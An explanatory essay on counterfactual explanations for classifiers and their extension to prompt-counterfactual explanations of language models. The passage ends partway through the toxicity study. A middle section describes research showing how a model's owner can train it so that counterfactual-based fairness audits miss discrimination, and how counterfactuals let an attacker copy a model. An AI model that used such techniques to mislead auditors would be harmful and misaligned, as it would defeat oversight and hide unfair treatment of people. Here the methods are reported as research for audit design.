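# Counterfactual explanations of black-box models and their limits for text generators

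## How counterfactual explanations work and what they take for granted

A counterfactual explanation states a change to a model's input that would have changed its output. For example, if a bank's software refuses someone a loan, the explanation might be that the bank would have offered it if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which they wrote with European data protection law in mind. They wanted explanations to help the recipient understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They argued that the recipient can do all of this without knowing how the software works inside.

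Many of the models that sort loan applications or web pages are black-box models, which people query for outputs without inspecting their inner workings. Inspection would often help little, since even the small neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' grades had 941 adjustable weights. A counterfactual explanation reports how the output depends on the input without describing the weights, so it is a claim about the model and not about the world. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) stress in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that changing an input and observing the output shows what drives the system's decision, but not necessarily what makes borrowers default.

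Researchers developed counterfactual explanations for classifiers, models that take a fixed set of features (income, age, the words on a page) and output one of a few classes. A language model outputs free text instead, so how much of the method still applies depends on the assumptions behind it. Many of these are visible in its two original versions.

### Removing words from a document

The older form grew out of online advertising. Advertisers do not want to appear beside pornography or hate speech, so firms run classifiers over web pages and keep advertisements off the pages that fail. Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, used one such firm's data on 25,706 pages, which were labeled for adult content and had a vocabulary of 73,730 words. A manager who wants to know why the classifier blocked a page learns little from 73,730 weights. Martens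 and Provost instead offered a handful of words from the page whose deletion changes its classification. For one page the words were "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" makes sense here because adult sites often open with a page that greets visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

Write D for the document, C for the classifier and c for the class that C gives to D. A set of words E explains the classification if three conditions hold:

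- every word in E occurs in D;
- C(D without E) ≠ c, so deleting the whole set changes the class;
- C(D without E′) = c for every smaller set E′ inside E.

The third condition is that the set must be irreducible, meaning that removing all of it changes the output but removing only part of it does not. Martens and Provost call this "minimal", which can be confusing because an irreducible set need not be the shortest one. Suppose a classifier adds 3 points for "adult", 2 for "enter" and 2 for "welcome", and blocks any page with 5 points or more. A page with all three words scores 7. Deleting "adult" lowers the score to 4 and unblocks the page. Deleting both "enter" and "welcome" lowers it to 3 and also unblocks the page, but deleting only one of them leaves the score at 5 and the page blocked. Both {adult} and {enter, welcome} are therefore irreducible, although the second set has twice as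 many words.

Deleting a word is simple here because the classifier receives a document as a "bag of words", a table of how often each word occurs (usually with extra weight for rare words) that doesn't record where. Removing a word means setting its entry to zero. A candidate explanation can therefore be written as a row of ones and zeros, one for each word in the vocabulary, showing which words are removed. A page of ordinary length has too many combinations to try them all, so Martens and Provost's search tests single words first. It then extends whichever combination has so far moved the score furthest towards the other class, one word at a time, and skips any combination that contains an explanation it has already found. Martens and Provost proved that for linear classifiers, in which each word adds a fixed amount to the score, the first explanation found is as short as possible, but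 there is no such guarantee for other models.

### Finding the nearest input with another output

Wachter and colleagues began from a geometric picture. Every possible input is a point in a space with one axis per feature. The decision boundary is the dividing line between inputs that receive one decision and inputs that receive another, and the ideal counterfactual is the closest point on the far side. To find it, they solve

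minimise over x′, maximise over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is a candidate for the counterfactual, f(x′) is the model's output for that candidate, and y′ is the desired output. The squared term measures how far f(x′) is from y′, and d(x, x′) measures how far the candidate is from the original. The number λ sets the weight of the squared term. Wachter and colleagues solve for x′ at one value of λ, raise λ, and solve again until f(x′) is close enough to y′. When λ is large enough, the solution is the candidate closest to the original among those that reach the target. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, write the same problem more directly as minimizing d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′.

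The person who receives a counterfactual explanation does not need to see inside the "black box" of the title, but whoever computes it may need to. Wachter and colleagues used a standard training algorithm that follows the slope of the model's output, which requires more access than querying the model. Martens and Provost's search needs only the model's scores.

Everything now hangs on d. Wachter and colleagues propose

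d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the features k. For each one it takes the size of the change, ignoring the sign, and divides it by MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of that feature in a set of data points P, such as the training data:

MADₖ = median over j in P of |Xⱼₖ − median(Xₖ)|

Xⱼₖ is the value of feature k for person j, and median(Xₖ) is the middle value of that feature across everyone in P. The formula gives the median of people's distances from that middle value. A given change counts as small when people differ widely on the feature. Using absolute differences instead of squared ones favours solutions that change only a few features, which are easier to put into a sentence.

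### A loan with two nearest answers

A lender might score applicants by doubling their income, in tens of thousands of dollars, and adding their years in the current job, then grant credit to those who score at least 15. An applicant who earns $50,000 and has held the job for 3 years scores 2 × 5 + 3 = 13, so the lender refuses. Either $10,000 more income or 2 more years in the job would have added the 2 missing points and secured the loan.

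Suppose the lender's data consist of five earlier applicants, with incomes of $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $70,000 and $200,000 and with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 years in their jobs. The median income is $50,000. The incomes differ from it by $20,000, $10,000, $0, $20,000 and $150,000, and the median of these differences is $20,000. The one very high earner hardly affects this figure but accounts for most of the standard deviation, which is about $62,000. The same steps give 2 years for time in the job. The raise is therefore at a distance of 10,000 / 20,000 = 0.5 and the wait at 2 / 2 = 1, so the raise is the nearer counterfactual.

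The same example shows why λ has to grow. At λ = 1, the formula gives a raise of $9,375, because a larger raise would increase the distance more than it would reduce the squared miss. With that raise, the applicant would score 14.875, and the lender would refuse again. At λ = 10, the raise is about $9,938, and it approaches $10,000 as λ increases.

Now rescale the features and leave the lending rule and the applicant exactly as they were.

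| How the features are scaled | Distance of $10,000 more income | Distance of 2 more years | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting, income in tens of thousands of dollars | 1 | 2 | income |
| No weighting, income in thousands of dollars | 10 | 2 | years |
| MAD of $20,000 and 2 years | 0.5 | 1 | income |
| MAD of $8,000 and 4 years | 1.25 | 0.5 | years |

The first two rows differ only in the unit of measurement, and dividing by the median absolute deviation removes that difference. It does not remove the difference between the last two rows, which could belong to two lenders with the same rule and different customers. The lending rule treats $5,000 of income and one year in the job as equal, since each is worth a point. The distance equates a year with a different amount, which depends on the spread of each lender's data and is $10,000 for one lender and $2,000 for the other. The nearest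 counterfactual changes income when that amount is above $5,000 and time in the job when it is below. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine two competing lenders whose data equate a year of work with $5,000 and with $10,000 of income. Under the rule above, the two changes would tie for the first lender, and the second lender would name income. None of these results depends on which change the applicant would find easier.

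Wachter and colleagues saw the same effect in their trials, where they looked for changes that would bring a law student's predicted grade to the average. For one student with above-average predictions, the unweighted squared distance produced a counterfactual that lowered the grade-point average from 3.7 to minus 1.6 and the entrance exam score from 48.0 to 45.9. For the same model and student, the weighted distance left the grade-point average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4. Wachter and colleagues call their distance a sensible first choice, to be refined for each subject and task, and they often prefer several diverse counterfactuals to a single nearest one.

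Fernández-Loría and colleagues extend Martens and Provost's word-removal procedure to continuous quantities such as income, which Wachter and colleagues had concluded could not easily be done. An applicant's income cannot be deleted like a word, so they "remove" a feature by setting it to a reference value, such as the average. An explanation is then an irreducible set of features whose replacement changes the decision. The five earlier applicants earned $78,000 on average and had 4 years in their jobs. Putting in the average income raises the score to 18.6, and the lender approves. Putting in the average time in the job raises it only to 14. So {income} is the only explanation, and waiting, which the nearest-input approach offers as a second way to get the loan, is not included. With medians as reference values there would be no explanation, because this applicant is exactly at the median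 for both features. The result therefore depends on the choice of reference values, which Fernández-Loría and colleagues leave to developers and people who know the field.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, draw a related distinction between necessary reasons, the part of an input that has to change, and sufficient reasons, the values it has to change to. They find that nearly all existing methods give sufficient reasons. The distinction hardly matters for a word that is either present or absent, because there is only one other value to change to. It matters a good deal for the loan. "Had the income not been $50,000" explains nothing, since the lender would also have refused at $40,000, so the explanation has to name the $60,000.

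### Valid, minimal, plausible

A counterfactual is valid if running the model on it changes the output. The raise of $9,375 fails that test. A counterfactual is minimal if it is the smallest possible distance from the original input. With the five earlier applicants as data, the raise of $10,000 is minimal, and the two-year wait is valid but not minimal. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) instead uses "minimality" for the number of features that change, and by that definition a raise of $30,000 is as minimal as one of $10,000.

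A counterfactual is plausible if the changed input could occur. The usual test is whether its values fit the data or are outliers. A grade-point average of minus 1.6 satisfies the formula, but no student could have one. Wachter and colleagues saw the same danger in image recognition, where changes too small for people to notice can make a classifier assign a picture to a different class. The changed picture is very close to the original but seems to lie just outside the range of real images. They concluded that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as from a close one. For text, Wang and colleagues replace plausibility with fluency, meaning that the altered passage should be grammatical and make sense. A page with six words missing may well be ungrammatical and make no sense, but this doesn't matter if the classifier uses only word counts.

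### How a language model produces text

A language model starts from a prompt, the text that a user or another program supplies. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From this sequence, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The system then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the sequence. It repeats the process with the longer sequence until the answer ends.

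A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The system divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely token and a high one makes the probabilities more even. If "yes" has an 80% probability and "no" 20% at temperature 1, the split becomes about 94 to 6 at temperature 0.5 and about 67 to 33 at temperature 2. At temperature zero, the system always takes the most likely token.

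Each token a text generator samples affects the ones that follow, so one different token early on can change the whole answer. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* that if someone tries to explain an output by changing the prompt, and the output changes, running the original prompt again might have produced the same change.

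### The assumptions

Barocas and colleagues examined counterfactual explanations together with the "principal reasons" that American credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants. Both kinds of explanation highlight a few features and omit the rest. The researchers argue that both are useful only under conditions that their advocates seldom state.

Some of these conditions concern the person's life outside the model. A change in a feature has to correspond to something the person can do. For example, there has to be a way to raise income without changing the other features. Features also have to be comparable using the training data alone, which is the scaling problem of the two lenders. Finally, the decision at hand has to be the only thing that matters, so that advice that helps with the loan does no harm elsewhere. An applicant who stays in a job to build up years of employment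 may be giving up better health insurance at another job.

The remaining conditions concern the model, and Barocas and colleagues group three of them together. The model has to be stable, so that a score of 15 still suffices when the applicant comes back. It also has to be monotone, meaning the score never falls when a feature moves further in the favourable direction. The loan rule above is monotone by construction, but a model that learned its rule from data may favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more. Finally, outcomes have to be binary, loan or no loan, although real lenders also set an interest rate.

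That last condition is about outcomes, and nothing in the list assumes that inputs are binary. Barocas and colleagues' own example uses income and length of employment, which both vary by degree. Treating inputs as binary comes from the tradition of Martens and Provost, in which a word is either in the document or not. Goethals and colleagues point out that this treats text as an unordered set of tokens. The simplification loses nothing for a bag-of-words classifier, which doesn't use word order. But a language model receives its prompt as a sequence, and deleting one word changes the context of every word after it.

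## What a counterfactual shows about a classifier's decision rule

A valid counterfactual gives the model's output for two inputs, one on each side of the decision boundary. In the loan example, it shows that $10,000 more income is enough to change the lender's decision. This result involves no approximation, because both outputs come from the model itself. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, describe this as a claimed advantage of counterfactual methods over other ways of explaining a finished model, some of which rely on a simpler model that imitates the original.

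The raise was sufficient only in a narrow sense. It was not necessary, since two more years in the job would also have secured the loan. It also would not secure a loan for every applicant. Someone with the same income and only 1 year in the job scores 11, and the raise would bring that score to 13, still 2 points short. The result holds only for this model, and an equally accurate one might treat the same applicant differently.

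Minimal and irreducible counterfactuals also identify changes that would not alter the decision. If the $10,000 raise is minimal, the lender would refuse every version of the applicant that is closer to the original. An irreducible set of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty set and the full set, and only deleting the full set changes the class. The six words that Martens and Provost found on the adult page therefore give 64 versions of the page, and the classifier blocks 63 of them.

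### What several counterfactuals add

Each further counterfactual helps to locate the boundary. The applicant's two options place it at $60,000 with 3 years in the job and at $50,000 with 5 years. Anyone who knows that the lender adds up points at fixed rates can draw a straight line through them to find the whole boundary, and can see that one year in the job counts as much as $5,000 of income. A neural network's boundary can bend, so two points reveal little about its shape elsewhere. Wang and colleagues favour diverse counterfactuals partly because each one can reveal a different logic behind the prediction.

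Counterfactuals can also show that a model relies on a feature it should not use. If changing only an applicant's recorded sex turns a refusal into an approval, the decision depended on sex. If the decision stays the same, the model may still use sex. Suppose a lender approves scores of 15 or more but deducts one point from women's scores. A woman who would otherwise score 15 gets 14, and changing her recorded sex secures the loan. A woman who would otherwise score 13 gets 12, and changing her recorded sex still leaves her below the threshold, although she lost the same point.

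Even when a protected attribute is left out of the data, other features can act as a proxy for it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues used the Facebook pages people had "Liked" to train a model to predict whether they were over 50. They then simulated a firm that advertises to the 1% of users with the highest predicted probability, those above 41.1%. The model gave one 34-year-old a probability of 42%. This person had Liked 64 pages, and removing the Like for any one of Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley, Neil Young, Leonard Cohen or the blog Brain Pickings would have stopped the advertisement. The counterfactuals establish that the model relies on these pages, but establishing that McCartney's fans on Facebook tend to be older would require other data.

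Counterfactuals also reveal shortcuts, which are patterns that held in the training data but have little to do with the task. If replacing a director's name changes the predicted sentiment of a film review from positive to negative, the classifier has probably learned which directors the reviewers liked.

### Sufficient changes and important features

A popular alternative to counterfactuals gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. To compute them, start with every feature at its reference value (for a word, absent), put in the actual values one at a time, and record how the output changes at each step. The change for a given feature depends on which features are already in place, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders:

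φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders [C(i and everything before it) − C(everything before i)]

Here n is the number of features, and C is the output with only the listed features in place. For a classifier that blocks web pages, C is 1 if it blocks the page and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the classifier blocks any page that contains "casino" or "poker", and a page contains both. Removing either word alone leaves the page blocked, but removing both unblocks it, so the pair is the only irreducible set. The Shapley values average each word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added back. Whichever word is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing, so each word's value is 0.5.

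If the classifier instead blocks only pages that contain both words, removing either one unblocks the page, so each word is an irreducible set by itself. The Shapley values are still 0.5 each, because the output now changes when the second word is added, and each word is second in half of the orders. Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed this pair of rules in abstract form, along with a stranger one that involves a third feature. The table applies all three rules to a page that contains "casino", "poker" and "bonus".

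| Pages that the classifier blocks | Irreducible sets | Shapley values of "casino", "poker" and "bonus" |
|---|---|---|
| Those with "casino" or "poker" | {casino, poker} | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Those with both "casino" and "poker" | {casino}, {poker} | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Those with exactly one of "casino" and "poker" and no "bonus", and those with all three words | {casino}, {poker}, {bonus} | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

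Under the last rule, removing "bonus" unblocks the page, yet the word's Shapley value is zero. Across the six orders in which the words can be added, adding "bonus" blocks the page in two, unblocks it in two, and has no effect in two, so its average effect is zero.

Irreducible sets are easy to misread too. Suppose either "casino" or "poker" is enough to get a page blocked. A manager who learns that the page would have passed if both words were removed may wrongly conclude that the classifier blocks only pages that contain both. The set must include at least one word from every combination that is enough to block the page, so a page with many separate combinations tends to need a long list of removals.

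Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same pattern in data on 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a company that arranged loans between individuals. They simulated a lender that refuses applicants whose predicted probability of default is above 23%. For one refused applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and the income to change. Changing either to the average would have been enough to get the loan, and SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5. If the threshold had been 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have needed both changes, but each weight would still have been 0.5.

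These weights refer to the decision. People more often use SHAP to explain the score behind it, and then a feature can have a large weight without affecting the decision. In another of Fernández-Loría and colleagues' examples, one feature raises the score from 2 to 22 and gets the largest of the three weights, although a score of 1 is enough for the decision. A feature can also contribute to the decision despite having a negative weight, as in their study of a charity mailing. The system in that study multiplied two predictions, the probability that a household would donate and the amount it would give. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative weight in the prediction of the amount, yet it was part of all six explanations they found for why the system had selected the household.

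Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP's designers did not set out to explain decisions. Importance weights also show how far each feature moved the score, which irreducible sets leave out. But one cannot work out from the weights what would have changed the decision.

### One decision, many explanations

A person who asks for an explanation usually gets one counterfactual or a few. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that a complex model can have thousands for a single decision, so someone has to choose. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the choice explicit by giving each feature a cost and searching first for the sets that move the score most per unit of cost. In the Facebook study, they assigned high costs to obscure pages so that the explanations would name familiar ones. For one user, the search without costs had returned "The Hollywood Gossip" and a memorial page. With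 costs, it explained the same decision with an entirely different set of pages: Pink Floyd, *Dancing With The Stars*, *The Ellen DeGeneres Show* and *American Idol*.

The choice of reference values can matter even more. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced features with the average for all borrowers, the Lending Club applicant described above had 15 explanations. When they instead used the values expected for similar applicants whom the lender would approve, the only explanation was that the applicant's annual income was $32,926 lower than expected. The loan amount no longer appeared because similar successful applicants had asked for about as much.

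Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not see the number of explanations as a drawback, since an order of preference can always single one out. But the lender usually decides that order. Barocas and colleagues warn that lenders can use this freedom in their own interest, and argue that lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations.

The most common preference is for changes that people can make. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a system that warns a man of a high risk of heart attack. An infinite penalty on changing his sex keeps it out of every explanation, however much it affects the score, so that the explanations can offer advice about daily habits. In a lending system, the same penalty would hide discrimination against women. Barocas and colleagues warn that a search for the easiest change may likewise conceal that a refusal depended largely on race, and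 lead applicants to believe that they controlled the outcome. They argue that the features that are hardest to change may be the ones to highlight if the purpose is to justify a decision or to show when someone should contest it.

In an example from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, a bank's system rejects a 65-year-old's loan application. It would have approved the loan if the applicant had been 5 to 10 years younger, or if they had had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more a year. Age weighed most in the decision, and the change in age is also the nearest counterfactual. But a bank that reports only feasible changes will mention the debt and the income, and the applicant will have no reason to suspect age discrimination. The advice is accurate, since those changes would have been enough, but it leaves out the main reason for the refusal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare the bank to a landlord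 whose building burned quickly because its materials broke fire regulations, and who tells the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had lined their walls with fountains instead of books.

Some behaviour has no counterfactual, because no change to the input alters it. If a lender refuses everyone, no change to an application would have secured a loan, even though the rule is very simple. A policy that applies to everyone can also stay hidden when counterfactuals do exist. If the lender in the loan example raises the passing score from 15 to 17, the applicant with 13 points will learn that $20,000 more income would have secured the loan. The passing score is not an input, so no counterfactual will show that $10,000 used to be enough.

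Explanations that work by removing evidence have a similar gap. A fraud detector lets most card payments through because nothing about them looks suspicious, which leaves no evidence to remove. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore focus on decisions that depart from the default, such as flagging a payment.

### A model trained to pass a fairness audit

So far, the lender has influenced only which counterfactuals people see. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model's owner can also train the model to produce misleading ones. They considered an auditor who compares how far rejected members of two groups are from their counterfactuals. If the average distances are similar, the model seems to treat the groups alike.

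The attack exploits the fact that many counterfactual searches start from a person's actual data and make a series of small changes, each of which reduces the value of the formula they are minimizing. Such a search can stop at a solution that no small change improves and miss a better one nearby. A slightly different starting point may lead it to a different solution.

The owner trains the model together with a small change δ, which is the same for everyone in the group that the owner wants to favour. The training has two stages:

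- In the first, the owner adjusts both δ and the model. The aims are to keep the model accurate, to keep δ small, and to make the model accept members of the favoured group whom it would otherwise reject once δ is added to their data.
- In the second, δ stays fixed and the owner adjusts only the model. It has to remain accurate while ordinary searches give both groups similar distances, and searches that start with δ added give the favoured group much shorter ones.

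In an illustration with loan data, a 32-year-old man at first seems to need changes about as large as a woman's, including more than two years of age and over $200 off the loan. After the owner adds half a year to the man's age, the search finds that $15 off the loan and one more month to repay it would be enough.

Slack and colleagues ran their main test on data that describe American communities by 99 features. The model predicts whether a community has violent crime, and the favoured group consists of communities that are not predominantly black. With Wachter and colleagues' search method, the average distance was 35.68 for predominantly black communities and 35.31 for the others, so an auditor would have seen almost no difference. Adding δ reduced the average for the favoured group to 1.76. The changes in δ totalled only 0.80 standard deviations across all features. The manipulated model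 was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 81.2% for an unmanipulated model.

δ had a smaller effect in the other tests. With three other search methods, it shortened the distances in the same data by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5, and in German credit data the factor was about 2 for all four methods. The manipulation was also not always well hidden. With DiCE, a method that returns several diverse counterfactuals, the average distances for the two groups of communities were 49.62 and 42.63 without δ, a gap that an auditor might notice.

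All of this can happen even when every counterfactual is valid. Slack and colleagues measured the distance of 1.76 from the original data, without δ, so acceptable inputs already lay that close to the favoured communities, but the ordinary search returned inputs 20 times as far away. The auditor wrongly assumes that a search for minimal counterfactuals has found them.

Slack and colleagues tried several defences. Adding random noise to the starting point worked best, and δ then shortened the distances by a factor of only 1.2, but the model's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Searching over fewer features or using a smaller network also weakened the attack, though the smaller network reduced accuracy from about 80% to 72%. For the attack to work, the owner has to know which search method the auditor will use, which Slack and colleagues consider realistic because public agencies often publish their tests.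 They also call for searches guaranteed to find the best solution, which would address the problem more directly.

### Copying a model from its counterfactuals

Two counterfactuals were enough to reconstruct the simple loan rule. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) tests how well this works against neural networks. The attacker submits a set of records, receives the model's decision and one counterfactual for each, and trains a new network on the records and counterfactuals together. Each query yields two examples, one on each side of the boundary. The study measures success by fidelity, the share of test cases in which the copy and the original give the same answer. For comparison, it also includes copies trained on decisions alone, with many more queries.

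| What the original model predicts | Fidelity with 250 queries | Fidelity with 1,000 queries | Fidelity from decisions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone in the US census earns over $50,000 | 92% | 94–95% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| Whether an offender in Florida will reoffend within two years | 90–91% | 92–94% | 71–85% (1,192 queries) |
| Whether a credit card user in Taiwan will default | 98% | 98–99% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

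The last column makes the attack look somewhat better than it is, because the copy used for comparison is weak. That copy, trained on decisions alone, classified 76% of incomes in the census data correctly. This is no better than predicting $50,000 or less for everyone, which would be right about three quarters of the time. Still, raising agreement from 81% to 94% removes about 70% of the disagreements and takes only 1,000 queries.

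Knowing the original network's design made little difference to the attacker's results. Querying with realistic records mattered more. When Aïvodji and colleagues' attacker queried the census model with random values instead, fidelity after 1,000 queries was only 84–86%. Firms can watch for suspicious patterns, but a few hundred queries are hard to tell apart from ordinary use, especially if the attacker spreads them over several accounts.

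Copies of the model also improved when it returned several counterfactuals per query. The obvious way to limit the lender's power to choose which counterfactuals applicants see is to show them many, or let them try out changes themselves, but this could also make the model easier to copy. Barocas and colleagues expect firms worried about their intellectual property, or about applicants gaming the system, to allow very little such access.

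## The assumption of a yes-or-no outcome

A lender that approves an application also sets an interest rate, so "approved" covers both expensive and cheap loans. Suppose the lender in the loan example charges 15% to anyone who scores at least 15 points, but 6% if they also owe less than $10,000 elsewhere. The applicant with 13 points owes $20,000. With $10,000 more income, the applicant would get a loan at 15%. That counterfactual is valid, but no raise would be enough to get the 6% rate, because that also requires paying off debt.

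Barocas and colleagues describe a careful borrower who would accept a loan only at a low rate. A counterfactual showing how to qualify for an expensive loan is useless to her, and she may not realise that it applies to only one rate. She might conclude that the lender has nothing cheaper to offer.

The problem is fairly easy to fix because an interest rate is a number. "A loan at 6% or less" is again a yes-or-no outcome, with its own decision boundary and its own counterfactuals. One counterfactual is $10,000 more income together with slightly over $10,000 less debt. But someone still has to choose the rate. Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender could ask applicants which rate they want, decide which rate would suit them, or pick the one that earns it the most.

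### Which differences between texts count

Free text has no scale for setting a target. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Almost any edit to a prompt changes some words in the answer, and the wording usually changes even when the same prompt is run twice. If every difference in wording counted as a different output, nearly every edit would be a valid counterfactual that explained nothing.

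Many of these differences don't matter to a reader. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of two answers that both suggest targeted radiation therapy, one in the active voice and one in the passive. But adding "not" to either answer would reverse the advice.

Someone therefore has to decide which differences between texts count before the search for a counterfactual can start. They can choose a property, such as toxicity, and rate every text for it. Or they can choose a relation between two texts, such as whether the new answer contradicts the original.

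### Scoring the prompt

*What If the Prompt Were Different?* (Goethals, Sedoc and Provost, 2025) outlined a method that uses a property of the text. In January 2026, Goethals and colleagues published a fuller version with an improved algorithm and new experiments. They call the explanations it produces prompt-counterfactual explanations, or PCEs.

The method adds a scoring classifier, a second model that reads a generated text and rates it for one property. Together, the two models take in a prompt and return a number, much like the classifiers for which researchers developed counterfactual explanations. The rating applies only to the generated text, so a rude prompt that leads to a polite answer counts as polite.

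A text generator still differs from an ordinary classifier because the score of its output, such as a sentiment score, changes from run to run. Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, an early language model, and the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". They ran it 100 times and rated the sentiment of each story. Most of the stories were negative, but some were positive, so it would be wrong to say that removing "horrible" changes the sentiment from negative to positive. The average over the 100 stories is below zero with the word and above zero without it, though many of the stories generated without it were still negative.

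A PCE therefore explains a prompt score, which summarises the scoring classifier's ratings of many texts generated from one prompt. It can be written as

p(S) = A(C(y₁), …, C(yₘ))

Here S is the prompt, y₁ to yₘ are the m texts that the generator produces from it, C is the scoring classifier, and A is the rule for combining the ratings, such as taking their average. Let t be the threshold above which the behaviour counts as present. A set E of elements of the prompt (words, for example) explains the behaviour if three conditions hold:

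- p(S) > t, so the original prompt shows the behaviour;
- p(S with E masked) ≤ t, so hiding the whole set takes the score across the threshold;
- p(S with E′ masked) > t for every smaller set E′ inside E.

The third condition again makes the set irreducible. The definition closely follows the one Martens and Provost gave for web pages, except that it requires a fall in the prompt score instead of a change of class.

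The choice of A can determine which words appear in the explanation. Suppose someone asks for "a sad story about a lost dog" and a classifier rates each story from −1 (very positive) to 1 (very negative). The table gives invented ratings for ten stories from each version of the prompt.

| Prompt | Ratings of the ten stories | Average | Share of negative stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | six at 0.8, four at −0.4 | 0.32 | 60% |
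| "sad" masked | six at 0.2, four at −0.6 | −0.12 | 60% |
| "lost" masked | four at 0.8, six at −0.4 | 0.08 | 40% |

The explanation depends on the criterion, even for the same model and the same texts. If the average has to fall to zero or below, the explanation is "sad". If at most half of the stories may be negative, it is "lost". If none may be negative, neither word alone is enough.

Goethals and colleagues leave the choice to the user, since it depends on what the user cares about. A publisher may be content if its stories are positive on average. A company whose chatbot produces toxic text 3 or 4 times in 100 will want to know which words to remove so that toxic text almost never appears, and will not care about average toxicity. Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that users need more systematic guidance on how to choose.

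### How the search works

Goethals and colleagues call their algorithm PCE-1. Its user supplies a generator, a scoring classifier, a prompt, a rule for combining the ratings and a threshold. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It generates a batch of texts from the original prompt and computes the prompt score. If the score isn't above the threshold, there is nothing to explain and the algorithm stops.
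2. It masks each element in turn by replacing it with underscores, generates a new batch of texts, and computes the prompt score again.
3. It ranks the elements by these scores. Any element whose masking is enough to take the score across the threshold is an explanation by itself.
4. It combines the remaining elements into pairs, then into sets of three, and so on. Within each size, it starts with the elements that lowered the score most. When a set works, the algorithm records it and discards all larger sets that contain it.
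5. It stops when it has found five explanations or when 60 seconds have passed.

Testing small sets first and discarding the larger ones keeps the explanations irreducible, at least as far as the sampled texts can show.

Each batch contained 10 texts, or 100 in the toxicity study. With batches of 10, a 12-word headline requires 10 texts for the original and 120 for the masked versions. If masking a single word is not enough, testing all 66 pairs takes another 660. The algorithm can use larger elements to reduce the number of texts, and in principle an element could be a whole document or a section of a company's policies.

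Goethals and colleagues tested PCE-1 on two small, openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (about 8 billion adjustable weights) and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 1B (about 1 billion).

| Study | Element | Explanations per prompt (Llama, OLMo) | Elements per explanation (Llama, OLMo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | word | 3.06, 4.77 | 1.12, 1.04 |
| Toxicity | word | 5.00, 4.43 | 1.08, 1.15 |
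| Negative sentiment | sentence | 2.47, 2.40 | 2.16, 2.22 |

The search stops at five explanations, so where the average is close to five, most prompts probably had more. In the first two studies, masking a single word was usually enough.

### Political leaning, toxicity and sentiment

The first study used news headlines from AllSides, a site that collects coverage of the same events from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The language models continued each headline into an article, and a scoring classifier, PoliticalBiasBERT, labeled the article left, center or right. The prompt score was the share of ten articles labeled right-leaning, with a threshold of five out of ten. Goethals and colleagues chose right-leaning text arbitrarily and could have studied left-leaning text the same way.

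Given the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", both models produced right-leaning articles in 8 out of 10 runs. For Llama, masking "RFK" reduced this to 3, as did masking "accusation" and "after" together. For OLMo, masking "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" reduced it to 0, and masking "challenges" or "to" reduced it to 1.

"Trump" unsurprisingly affects the political leaning of an article, but the effect of "to" is harder to explain. Goethals and colleagues consider explanations with unexpected words like "to" especially valuable, because nobody would suspect these words from reading the headline. But the result may be due more to the small number of texts, or to the underscores disrupting the headline whichever word they cover, than to the word itself.

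Goethals and colleagues also combined individual explanations by counting how often each word appeared in them relative to how often it appeared in the headlines. "IMF", "Netanyahu" and "Trump" ranked high for both models. They then searched 21,382 headlines they had not yet analysed, selected the 100 richest in the 20 highest-ranking words and another 100 at random, and had OLMo write articles for both groups. In a further test, they replaced the 20 words in the first group with synonyms from ChatGPT, turning "lawsuit" into "legal case" and "Netanyahu" into "Israeli prime minister".

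The toxicity study examined much rarer behaviour. Goethals and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings, some known to lead language models to toxic text. They ran each prompt 100 times on both models. Most prompts never produced a toxic text, and the overall rate for OLMo was 0.6%. They looked for explanations only for the worst prompts, with a threshold of 5 toxic texts in 100.

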